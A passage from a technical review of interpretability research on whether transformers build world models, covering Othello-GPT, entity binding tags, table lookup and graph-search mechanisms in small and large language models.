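and compared this with the usual distance at that stage of a legal game. After an illegal move, the steps tend to be shorter than usual. A score based on the four steps before and the four from the suspect move onwards ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one 68% of the time. Features from a sparse autoencoder raised this to 75%. Neither is good enough for a dependable alarm. At the threshold chosen for the raw activations, 37% of legal replacement moves also set it off.

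These results show that Othello-GPT's activations register broken rules, but the study made no edits to test whether the signals affect the model's predictions. The model itself occasionally breaks the rules. Of 1,000 complete games the researchers sampled from it, 115 contained an illegal move.

### What a model assumes in a new task

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. They gave each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, and had it label other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. If the model generalises by board, two move orders that lead to the same board should get the same label, while different boards should often get different ones.

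The transformer scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A network with no earlier training on Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it recovers "enough of" the board to find those moves, but not necessarily the rest.

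Random labels are a harsh test, however, because nothing about one board helps to predict the label of another. Earlier training helped a great deal on more natural tasks. After learning to report which colour had more discs, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. What it had learned about the board was therefore useful for more than predicting moves.

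The same study includes a test from physics. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A program searched for the formula that best fitted the transformer's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One depended on a single mass and not on distance at all. When the researchers used a simple predictor that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found the right law every time.

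Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the experiment. It had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. Even after training, the tokens gave a distorted picture of space, and the force law needs accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training prompts. Their transformer then learned the orbits well. It fitted an ellipse, as Kepler had done, when given a long history, and represented Newtonian forces when given only the most recent positions.

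An ellipse is a coherent model of an orbit, even though it contains no forces. A network that fails a test for Newton's model therefore lacks that model, but it could still have a different world model.

### When a rough map is good enough

According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, a world model has to preserve the answers its task requires, not every detail. By that standard, even the taxi model trained on shortest routes is good enough for a city without roadworks, despite its inexact map. But its users may not know in advance which answers they will need.

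*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) shows the harm this can do. A limit order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. Chen and Glasserman trained transformers on simulated books in which every valid event was equally likely to come next. Given the current book, its history doesn't help predict the next event, so a model has no good reason to treat two histories that lead to the same book differently.

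Between 95% and 99% of the sequences the models generated were valid, but their compression scores were only 42% to 61%. In one example, a model gave the same buy order a probability of 28% after one history and 0.2% after another, though both histories led to the same order book. The typical discrepancy was much smaller. For the two models trained on random sequences, history shifted about 6% or 7% of the probability for the next event. A trader using such a model would still see patterns in the market that did not exist.

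Changes to training can make a model more consistent. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 on the taxi random walks for a transformer that also learned to predict its own next internal state. Training a model to predict several tokens ahead is another option, but it can add false links to the map. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues trained a very small model on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data.

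### A test for language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks trained on a single world. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues also gave general language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues, but it passed the compression test for only 21% of states. The best of the eight models passed for 53%. All eight are now very old, and the compression tests in the order-book study used transformers trained from scratch, so these results are weak evidence about current language models.

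*Grid-Bench* (2026) covers more recent models but tests a different ability, reporting the complete state of a small grid world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. Every model sometimes gave the right state for a long history after getting an earlier part of it wrong. That would be odd if a model simply updated one stored state, since an error should carry forward unless a later event overwrites it. But *Grid-Bench* doesn't compare different histories that end in the same state.

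A decisive test would use a world that the model has never seen, such as an invented street plan given in the prompt. Researchers would write pairs of equally long histories, with some pairs ending at the same junction and others at different junctions. They would ask about legal turns, distances and routes around a closed street, choosing questions that the model couldn't answer by copying from the prompt. They would also compare the probabilities of the answers directly, without a threshold.

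The next step would be to find where the activations encode the taxi's location and transfer that part from one history to the other. The transfer should change nothing if both histories end at the same junction, but if they end at different junctions, it should change the answers to all the questions, not just the next turn. The model's mistakes would also help show whether it uses one map, because a model with a single faulty map would leave out the same street however the taxi had arrived, while a model that relied on fragments would leave it out after only some histories.

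## Are relations held as geometry or looked up when needed?

A model may be able to answer questions about relations stated in a prompt without a map, by tagging each item as it reads and using the tags to retrieve the right one when a question comes. Suppose the prompt is "Ann lives in Rome, Bo lives in Oslo" and the question is where Bo lives. A model with a map of these relations might place Bo near Oslo in its activations, but a model that looks things up needs only a way to get from "Bo" to "Oslo" once it reads the question.

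### Tags that pair a person with a city

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that language models add a tag to each item, which they called a binding ID. In the example, the activations at the four names would be

Ann + p₁, Rome + c₁, Bo + p₂, Oslo + c₂,

where p₁ and c₁ are the person and city versions of the first tag. To answer a question about Bo, the model finds the city whose tag matches Bo's.

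They tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using similar sentences about people and countries. From 500 samples they estimated the average difference between the second tag and the first. Adding this difference to the first place and subtracting it from the second swaps the places' tags. In the example, Rome would carry c₂ and Oslo c₁, so the model should now answer that Ann lives in Oslo. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

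| Tags swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Places | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last row is the most convincing evidence, because two edits that merely damaged the activations would not cancel out. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. In a harder task, a larger model had to work out where a person lived, then use the city to find their favourite colour. Swapping tags changed these answers too, so the tags affect more than answers to the direct question.

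The swap fails under some conditions. When two tags lie close together, the model does little better than guessing. When the item was a whole biography instead of one word, editing its first token did not move the link. Feng and Steinhardt also found a multiple-choice task in which another model stored each answer's letter directly with the end of the answer's text, instead of using a shared tag.

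### Pointers that lead back to the answer

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how a model follows such tags. According to the paper, the tags record the order in which items appear. By this account, the activation at "Oslo" in the example holds the city itself, a tag for "second city" and a tag for "second person". When the question mentions Bo, the final token receives a copy of the "second person" tag, called the pointer. Attention matches the pointer with the same tag at "Oslo" and retrieves the "second city" tag. A second match, on that tag, retrieves "Oslo".

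Like an induction head, the model here attends to an earlier match, but it matches two copies of an abstract tag rather than the current word itself.

A second prompt can help test whether the final token's activation contains the answer or only a pointer to it. This prompt reads "Bo lives in Lima, Ann lives in Cairo" and also asks about Bo, so the answer is Lima, the first city. We replace the final token's activation in the first prompt with the one from the second. If the transferred activation contains the finished answer, the model will output "Lima". Rome, the first city in the first prompt, is the wrong answer to both prompts, but the model will output it if the activation contains only a pointer to the first city.

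Prakash and colleagues ran this test on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, using stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. When they patched any layer from 34 to 52, the model consistently named the drink that neither prompt had asked for. When they patched layer 56 or later, it named the drink from the second prompt. The result in the earlier layers is strong evidence for a pointer because moving a finished prediction can't produce it, though that could explain the results of the late patches between grids and rings.

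Swapping the tags at the characters and containers changed the answer only if the researchers also froze the activations at the drinks. Without the freeze, both copies of a tag change together and still match. The researchers also tested sentences that state a link between two characters, such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions". Between layers 24 and 31, editing the sentence alone or the question alone had no effect, but editing both did. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the researcher changed one half of a matching pair. All these tests used stories with two characters, and only 80 samples that the model had already answered correctly.

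### Three kinds of retrieval at once

With longer lists, order of mention is not a reliable guide. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 groups and found that models combine three kinds of retrieval. Telling them apart takes at least four pairs. Suppose the two prompts are:

| Position | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, Rome | Bo, Rome |
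| 2 | Bo, Oslo | Ann, Lima |
| 3 | Cy, Lima | Cy, Oslo |
| 4 | Di, Cairo | Di, Cairo |

The first prompt asks where Di lives, and the second asks where Ann lives. Patching the final token's activation from the second prompt into the first gives a different answer for each kind of retrieval:

| Kind of retrieval | What the patch carries over | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | Oslo |
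| Lexical | "the pair with Ann" | Rome |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "Lima" | Lima |
| None | nothing | Cairo |

The reflexive kind exists because a transformer can only use earlier tokens when it processes each token. Suppose it reads "Ann lives in Rome". To answer "Where does Ann live?", the model can store "Ann" with "Rome" as it reads, and later search for the place where it stored "Ann". This doesn't work for "Who lives in Rome?", because the model has not yet seen "Rome" when it reads "Ann". Instead, it stores a pointer back to "Ann" at "Rome" and retrieves that pointer when it processes the question.

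Positional retrieval controlled the answer for the first and last of 20 groups, but explained only about 20% of answers for groups in the middle. Many of the other answers came from groups near the right position, so the positional signal was still present but imprecise. The lexical and reflexive signals were much more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

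They summed up the mixture in a formula for the score of group i,

Yᵢ = w · N(i; i_P, σ²) + L · [i = i_L] + R · [i = i_R].

Here N is a bell curve centred on position i_P, whose width σ also depends on the position. A bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. L and R, the strengths of the lexical and reflexive signals, depend on which groups those signals pick out. On a scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of a small Gemma model. A rule that always chose the exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 scored by a rule that treated all groups alike.

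Lexical and reflexive retrieval fail if the patch refers to something absent from the first prompt. If Ann lives in Quito in the second prompt but the first prompt doesn't mention Quito, the pointer has no target and the model falls back on position. Applied one layer later, the same patch makes the model answer "Quito", because by then the activation contains the answer itself. Long stretches of filler text between the groups also weaken lexical retrieval and blur the positional signal for early groups.

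### Tags can form a grid of their own

Looking things up does not rule out geometry, because the tags themselves can have a layout. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each person, such as "Ann was born in Rome and lives in Lima. Bo was born in Oslo and lives in Cairo." They numbered the people and the relations in order of mention:

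| | Relation 1, born in | Relation 2, lives in |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1, Ann | Rome | Lima |
| Person 2, Bo | Oslo | Cairo |

Researchers searched the activations of two models with 8 billion parameters for directions that predicted both numbers. When the answer words were plotted along the two best directions, they formed a grid with one cell for each combination of person and relation.

The grid also affects the model's answers. To answer a question such as "like Ann to Lima, Bo to?", the model needs the relation from the example (relation 2) and the person from the question (person 2), which together identify Cairo. Shifting the relation number at an example's answer lowered the original answer's score and raised the score of the answer in the next cell. Disturbing the grid's directions reduced accuracy, while disturbing random directions had little effect.

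This grid reflects the order in which the text mentions things rather than how they are related in the world. If the text gave the same facts but mentioned Bo first, Bo would become person 1 and the cells would change places. The numbers also don't show which cities are close together. A clear grid in a plot of activations could therefore be an index for looking things up rather than a map of the things themselves.

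### Lining up headers with cells

A table has real rows and columns, but a prompt presents it as a single sequence. Take this table:

| Name | Born | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | Rome | Lima |
| Bo | Oslo | Cairo |
| Cy | Paris | Quito |

Written row by row, it becomes

Name Born Lives / Ann Rome Lima / Bo Oslo Cairo / Cy Paris Quito.

To find where Bo lives, a model can find "Bo", work out that "Lives" is the third header, and take the third entry in Bo's row. "Cairo" is two words after "Bo" but six after "Lives". In a table with C columns, a cell in row r comes rC words after its header, so extra columns make it harder to match a cell to its header. A model that picks the wrong column can answer "Oslo", which is also in Bo's row.

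Written column by column, the table becomes

Name: Ann Bo Cy / Born: Rome Oslo Paris / Lives: Lima Cairo Quito.

"Cairo" is now two words after "Lives" but eight after "Bo". The model has to work out that Bo is the second name and take the second entry under "Lives". Extra rows make this harder, and a mistake produces "Lima" or "Quito", which are in the right column but the wrong row.

Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested both formats on tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. They asked three small models about 300 tables of each shape. The figures are column-by-column accuracy minus row-by-row accuracy, in percentage points:

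| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Coder 3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen 3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

The mistakes followed the same pattern. When Qwen Coder read the widest tables row by row, it chose a cell in the right row 69% of the time but one in the right column only 4% of the time. When it read the tallest tables column by column, it got the column right 77% of the time and the row right 7%.

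A model that had rebuilt the table as a grid should have done about equally well with both formats. These models evidently kept whichever relation linked items that were close together in the text. Ma and colleagues found a similar but weaker effect in lists, when they scattered the members of a group instead of keeping them together. However, they did not look inside the models, and larger models may do better.

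*NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence that lookup can work without a reliable grid. The researchers asked models for a cell either through an ordinary question, such as what the result was on a certain date, or by its row and column numbers. GPT-4o was right 68% of the time with ordinary questions and 26% with row and column numbers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66% and 6%. These results may overstate the gap, because the researchers had GPT-4o write the ordinary questions and dropped those it answered wrongly. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, scored 81% and 66%, so written reasoning seems to make up for much of what the other models lack. All three models are now old.

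### Rows by name, columns by counting

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, tracked attention in 16 models answering questions about tables. Early layers spread their attention over the whole table. Middle layers concentrated on a few relevant cells, for instance "China" and the header "Gold" when the question was which nation won the most gold medals. In late layers, attention spread out slightly and the table contributed more to the output.

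In five of the models, they then blocked attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time. Blocking it in either of the first two quarters lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking it in the last quarter did little harm to the Llama models. One lost 6.5 points, compared with 58.8 when attention was blocked in the first quarter. The Qwen models needed the table throughout, so the division into three stages is less clear for them. In a smaller set of lookup questions, the middle layers had missed the right cell in 53% of Llama's errors and 74% of Qwen's. These tests show in which layers a model reads the table, but not whether it finds a cell by its coordinates or by matching words.

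Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?*, edited the information about rows and columns directly. Their main model, Qwen3-4B, read tables row by row, with a vertical bar between cells. A linear probe on its activations predicted a cell's column number well and its row number less well. The predicted column number rose by one with each cell and returned to zero at each new row, as if the model were counting the bars. The numbers were readable at the bars in early layers, but at the cells only in later layers.

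Zhang and colleagues then swapped columns or rows in the table and patched attention heads with their outputs from the original table. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a complete change in the model's preference:

| Heads chosen because they encode | Effect |
|---|---|
| Column number, at the bars | 0.958 |
| Row number, at the bars | 0.527 |
| Column number, at the cells | 0.025 |
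| Row number, at the cells | 0.006 |

They also averaged the differences in activations between neighbouring column headers. Adding this vector moved the model's choice one column along, and adding multiples of it moved the choice further. For a move of four columns to the right, the sum of the vectors for one and three columns worked about as well as the vector for four (effects of 1.169 and 1.079). The columns therefore lie roughly along a line that the model uses. Moving four columns to the left had an effect of only 0.367, so the line is not perfectly regular.

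Finding the right row seems to depend more on matching names. Removing 20 heads that attend from the row's name in the question to the same name in the table cut accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%, while removing 20 random heads lowered it by 13.8 points. With the name-matching heads removed, only 29.4% of answers came from the right column but the wrong row. Most answers were wrong in other ways, so these heads probably do more than find the row.

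In a single lookup, then, this model finds the row by retrieval and the column by geometry. Its column count also drifts away from the true value as a table gets wider, which could explain the failures on wide tables in Ma and colleagues' experiment, though they used other models. Not every ordered quantity is represented as such a clean line. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar found one-dimensional curves only for orders that a model can work out locally from the tokens. Orders that required combining information from several positions, or extracting meaning, gave more complicated or incoherent shapes.

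### Which questions need a layout

Retrieval is enough when the prompt states the answer as a single link, such as where Bo lives or which word followed "apple" earlier in a walk. A chain of lookups can reach an answer a few links away, but each lookup uses layers. In the drink stories, the model finished its second lookup only around layer 56. A similar limit may explain why Gemma-31B always named the next day in a scrambled week correctly but often failed to count several days ahead until it wrote out each step.

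Other questions depend on many links at once, such as how far apart two words are on a grid, which word is two steps below another, or whether two routes end at the same junction. No single tag holds the answer, so the model needs either a layout or many coordinated lookups. Models did poorly on "two steps down", as one would expect if they mostly rely on retrieval.

This supports the third view, because a layout could be present but unused if the model has little need for it and can answer most questions by looking up links. It also supports the second view, since retrieval by tag extends copying to questions that don't repeat the prompt's wording. But tags are more than a side effect, because they encode who lives where, change the model's answers, and can be used to answer more than one question. They therefore meet the causal condition for a world model, even though they don't form a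 map.

A probe designed to find a map can easily miss links stored as matching tags. Suppose a tag is +1 for the first pair and −1 for the second, so that a person and a city are linked if their tags match. A linear probe that reads both activations can't detect a match, just as linear probes could not read black and white discs in Othello-GPT. Dirichlet energy could also miss the links, because the person and city versions of a tag are different vectors and need not be close together. The polar probe, which learns a transformation before it measures distances, would find the links if that transformation brought matching tags together.

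A probe may also miss the answer because it is applied too early. In lexical retrieval, the model finds the pair that contains "Ann" only after it processes the question. Before then, a probe applied to the names may find only the information needed to work out the answer.

Researchers could test whether a model uses an index based on order of mention or a map of the relations by giving it the same facts in a different order. Reordering the facts should change the index tags but not the shape of a map.

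## Does finding a path involve searching a stored graph?

Suppose a prompt lists the links of a graph and asks for a route from A to G. The model writes one node at a time, so it must first choose among A's neighbours. It can find them all in the list, but to choose the one that leads to G it needs information about nodes several steps away. It could get this by search, combining individual links as it processes the prompt, or by lookup, if training has already stored in its weights which nodes lead where. Small networks trained to find paths have learned both methods, and some have learned a layout of the graph that makes most of the search unnecessary.

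### Reaching further with each layer

Take a chain of four nodes, A–B–C–D. Let M be its adjacency matrix with an extra 1 for each node and itself, so that a walk may also stay where it is. Multiplying by M replaces each node's row with the sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The row for A becomes:

| Matrix | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| M² | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
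| M³ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Each entry counts the walks of that length from A to a node, so an entry above zero means A can reach that node. D is three steps away, so its entry is first above zero in M³.

Attention can do the same job, because it also adds up information from other positions. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a simplified transformer that receives the adjacency matrix directly, one row per node, and says which pairs of nodes are connected. Its first layer can go straight from M to M³. If a node's query, key and value all hold its immediate neighbourhood, two nodes can match when they are up to two steps apart, since their neighbourhoods overlap, and the copied value adds a third step. The next layer starts with a reach of three and triples it again, so L layers reach

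3ᴸ steps.

Ye and colleagues proved that this limit is exact when the weights are not negative. An L-layer network can handle every graph whose diameter (the longest distance between two connected nodes) is at most 3ᴸ, but it must fail on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. As predicted, trained two-layer networks were reliable only for pairs up to 9 steps apart, and three-layer networks only for pairs up to 27 steps apart.

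### When training settles for a shortcut

A network that is capable of implementing the general method may still learn something else. Ye and colleagues trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind but almost always wrong on a graph made of two separate chains of ten nodes. Connected nodes in that graph are at most 9 steps apart, so a two-layer transformer is capable of handling it.

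Their analysis of the simplified network suggests that it went wrong by learning to count nodes' links as a way to guess whether two nodes are connected. This shortcut works well in random graphs, where nodes with many links usually belong to the same connected piece. Training pushes the network towards the shortcut when connected pairs are too far apart for the general method, because only the shortcut gets them right. Training on disconnected graphs has the opposite effect, because the shortcut wrongly treats nodes in separate pieces as connected.

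Ye and colleagues fixed this by removing the graphs that were too hard. When they trained the same ordinary transformers only on graphs with a diameter of at most 9, the models also handled the two chains. The simplified network tolerated a small share of harder graphs in training. However, some training graphs had to be at the limit. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3 steps, failed to extend the method to longer distances when it trained only on graphs with a diameter of at most 2. A model that fails on long routes may therefore have enough layers but have trained on the wrong mix of graphs.

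### Climbing from the goal to the root

Finding a path requires choosing each next step, not just knowing that the goal is reachable. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) worked out how one small network made this choice. They trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer on random binary trees of 16 nodes. The prompt listed the links in shuffled order, followed by a goal and the root, and the model had to write the path from root to goal. It produced the exact path for 99.7% of unseen trees.

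Suppose the links are 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 5→6 and 5→7, and the goal is 6. In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so going backwards never requires a choice. The first layer copies the start of each link onto its end, so the token for 6 in the link 5→6 also carries 5. It also copies the goal to the last position. The head in the second layer then attends to the link that ends in 6 and copies 5 to the last position. The third layer finds 2 in the same way, and the fourth finds 1, the root. The model then has the chain 6, 5, 2, 1 and can output 2, the node after the root on the path to 6. With six layers, it can follow at most five links backwards.

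To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. If the head carries only that node, the swap should do no harm. For paths of up to five links, the model kept nearly all its performance. This is much more specific evidence than a probe would give, because the swap changes everything about the tree except the one fact that the head is supposed to carry. (Reading planned moves from other networks' activations is a separate matter.)

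For longer paths, the model also climbed from other nodes, storing these partial paths at tokens it no longer needed, such as commas, and joining them where they overlapped. A linear probe could read the stored partial paths with an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. Replacing the stored activations with those from another tree had almost no effect on predictions for paths of up to five links but changed the predictions for longer ones.

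When even that was not enough, the last two layers raised the scores of the current node's children, except those that were dead ends. So the model could search the tree to a limited depth, and beyond that it used this rule of thumb to guess. Each step up the tree is a lookup in the prompt, much like the two-step retrieval in the drink stories, but repeated until it connects the goal with the current node.

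### Merging sets of reachable nodes

Most graphs are harder to search than trees because a node can have several parents, so a path traced backward from the goal can branch. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles to predict the next node on a path from a start node to a goal node.

They found that the trained models search from every node at once. Each node's activation holds a set of nodes it can reach. In each layer, the model copies the set of one of the farthest nodes in that set and merges the two. If A's set extends two steps to C, and C's set extends two steps to E, A's merged set extends four steps to E. The distance each set covers can therefore double with every layer.

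Saparov and colleagues checked this on 2,000 graphs. They changed attention weights one at a time to find which mattered, then tested which nodes' information each of those weights depended on. Chains of merges explained almost all the trained models' answers, but the method didn't find such chains in an untrained model. The merging was often suboptimal, since the models had more layers than they needed. This may be why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could handle searches of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones.

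The training graphs affected performance here too. Simple random graphs rarely require a search of more than one or two steps, and a model trained on them did badly on longer searches. A model trained on an even mixture of search depths was nearly perfect.

The chance of successfully training an eight-layer model fell towards zero as the graphs grew, and making the models bigger didn't help. Some models were allowed to write out a depth-first search, which follows one branch and backs up at dead ends. This removed the need for extra layers, but larger graphs were still hard to learn. Saparov and colleagues concluded that scale alone would not produce robust search. All their models were very small, though, so this is weak evidence about today's language models.

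In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, proved that a two-layer transformer can learn written depth-first search by gradient descent and apply it to new graphs, given suitably arranged training data. The first layer copies each link's start onto its end, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' model, and the second finds a linked node that the written search has not yet visited. A single layer would need to be far wider, with a size that grows with the square of the number of nodes. With k layers, where k is at least 3, the model can also look ahead

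1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps

before it commits to a branch. The constructions reach very different distances:

| Layers | Climbing from the goal | Look-ahead in a list of links | Powers of a given matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| 6 | 5 | 9 | 729 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger partly because that network receives the complete matrix and lets every node attend to every other. A language model has to assemble the graph from text, and each token can use only what came before it.

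Transformers can also use written steps in place of additional layers when finding paths in trees. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses one-layer transformers that write the path from goal to root and then reverse it. In such cases, much of the search takes place in the text the model writes.

### Tables of links and destinations

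If a model always works with the same graph, it can store the answers. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, trained transformers on paths through one fixed graph. The prompt named only a start and a target. The weights came to hold two tables, one of which nodes are linked (adjacency) and one of which nodes lead to which targets (reachability). In a simplified version, the score for moving from node i to node v on the way to target t is

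A(i, v) + R(t, v),

where A is 1 if i links to v, and R is 1 if v leads to t. Only a node that meets both conditions scores 2.

However, the reachability table contains only what the training paths showed directly. Consider a graph with the links A→B, A→E, B→C and C→D, and a model that has seen the paths A B C, A E and C D. It now has to go from A to D:

| Next node | Linked from A | On a training path to D | Score | Score if B C D had also been in training |
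|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights store every link the route needs, but B never appeared on a path to D in training, so the model can't identify B as the right next step. It may even skip B and output C or D. A model that searched would find the route by joining B→C and C→D. *ALPINE* is therefore evidence of lookup, and it shows the limits of lookup fairly clearly.

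A model can also combine stored links with those in the prompt. In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained five-layer models on small graphs cut out of one larger graph. They used circuit tracing, which follows, layer by layer, the features that contribute to a prediction. When the right path was 4→5→7, the model merged the links 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicted 5. In denser graphs, it merged links in later layers. Given a single node without a graph, the same kind of model could name the node's neighbours from memory.

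The two sources sometimes conflicted. In one set of runs, the models' paths were more often valid in the large graph than in the part shown in the prompt, so the models were using remembered links that the prompt had left out. A path that looks like the result of a search may therefore depend partly on what the model learned in training. The traces identify tokens that contributed to a prediction but are less direct evidence than Brinkmann and colleagues' swaps.

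### Learning to abandon an invalid step

A table of links makes it easy to catch mistakes such as the jump from A to D, but a model trained only on correct paths never has to check for them. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) added training examples in which an otherwise valid path ended with an impossible step, followed by a special abort token. The models were trained to predict only the abort token in these examples, so they weren't trained to make the mistakes.

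The check requires the model to consider the previous node and the current one together. Suppose p→i and q→j are links but p→j and q→i are not. If the model gave each node a score and added the two up, the valid pairs and the invalid pairs would have the same total, so no threshold could separate them. A linear probe fails to read black and white discs in Othello-GPT for the same reason. Feng and colleagues showed that an MLP can solve the problem with one unit for each node v, which computes

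max(0, [i = v] + A(p, v) − 1).

The bracket is 1 if v is the current node and 0 otherwise. The unit is therefore active only if v is the current node and the previous node p links to it. If no unit is active, the step was invalid.

Interventions on trained models with one layer and two heads supported this account. The table gives the probability of aborting after an impossible step to a node that could still reach the target:

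| Edit | Probability of aborting |
|---|---|
| None | 0.987 |
| Attention to the previous node removed in the main head | 0.089 |
| Attention to the previous node removed in both heads | 0.008 |
| Previous node replaced so that the step is valid | 0.001 |
| MLP output removed | 0.000 |

Removing attention to the target or to the current node had little effect. The models had also learned to associate dead ends with aborting. When the current node could not reach the target, they aborted with a probability of about 0.72 even after the step was made valid. This makes sense, because more than a third of the abort examples happened to end at such nodes.

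Feng and colleagues then let a program restart the model from the original prompt whenever it aborted or its path ended in the wrong place. With their largest model, the final path was valid in 98.9% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the size of the graph, compared with 95.0% to 98.3% without abort training. The improvement required fewer than 0.1 extra attempts per problem. In mazes, the method raised the share of valid routes by 9.3 percentage points. In a number puzzle, where each step is a calculation, it raised the share of correct solutions by 8.2 points, though the model still failed on about half the puzzles.

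On the fixed graphs, the abort signal also comes from a lookup. The model compares the latest step with stored links and doesn't need to search for a better route until the next attempt.

### Why the path-star problem defeats next-token training

Path-star graphs look easier than any of these, yet models trained with the graph in the prompt fail to solve them. In the original study, *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with new node names and a new order of links each time. On new graphs of the same shape with d arms, the model found the right path about once in d attempts, as if it had picked an arm at random.

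Suppose the root R has two arms, R–a–b–c and R–x–y–z, and the goal is z, so the correct path is R–x–y–z. The model is trained with teacher forcing, meaning that it predicts each node while seeing the correct nodes before it. Given x, it can predict y by finding x in the list of links and copying the next node, as an induction head would, and it can predict z from y in the same way. Only predicting x requires the model to use the goal, and it learns nothing about how to do that from the other predictions. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues.

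Learning to predict x by itself is very hard. The model has to get from z to y and then from y to x, and a mistake at either step makes the answer wrong. With c possible operations at each of l steps, only one of the cˡ combinations would be right, and a nearly right one would get no credit.

The tests fit this explanation. Models that Bachmann and Nagarajan put on a wrong arm followed it to its end almost every time. Models trained to write the path in reverse, from goal to root, learned the task easily because each step was then a simple lookup. Hiding the correct nodes during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models couldn't even learn the training examples. Models also failed on small graphs, even those with two arms of length five, according to *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024).

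Brinkmann and colleagues' model succeeded, even though it also learned by next-token prediction from links in the prompt. A likely reason is that random trees contain goals at many distances, so a model can learn to climb one link before it has to climb five. Paths in these trees can also fork several times, so copying a child of the current node often gives the wrong answer. Saparov and colleagues also trained on a mixture of distances, and their best model was nearly perfect on star-shaped graphs. The path-star failure therefore depends on the training data and doesn't show that transformers can't search a graph in the prompt.

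### A layout that replaces the search

Noroozizadeh and colleagues had transformers store the path-star graph in their weights instead of reading it from the prompt, and the transformers then found paths they had never seen. The most demanding test used graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. The models trained on the individual links and, for 75% of the end points, on only the first node of the path. Because they weren't trained on the later nodes of any path, the Clever Hans cheat couldn't have affected them. For the remaining end points, they chose the right first node with up to 100% accuracy.

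This is surprising if the weights hold only a table of links. In such a table, the score for a link from u to v is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v),

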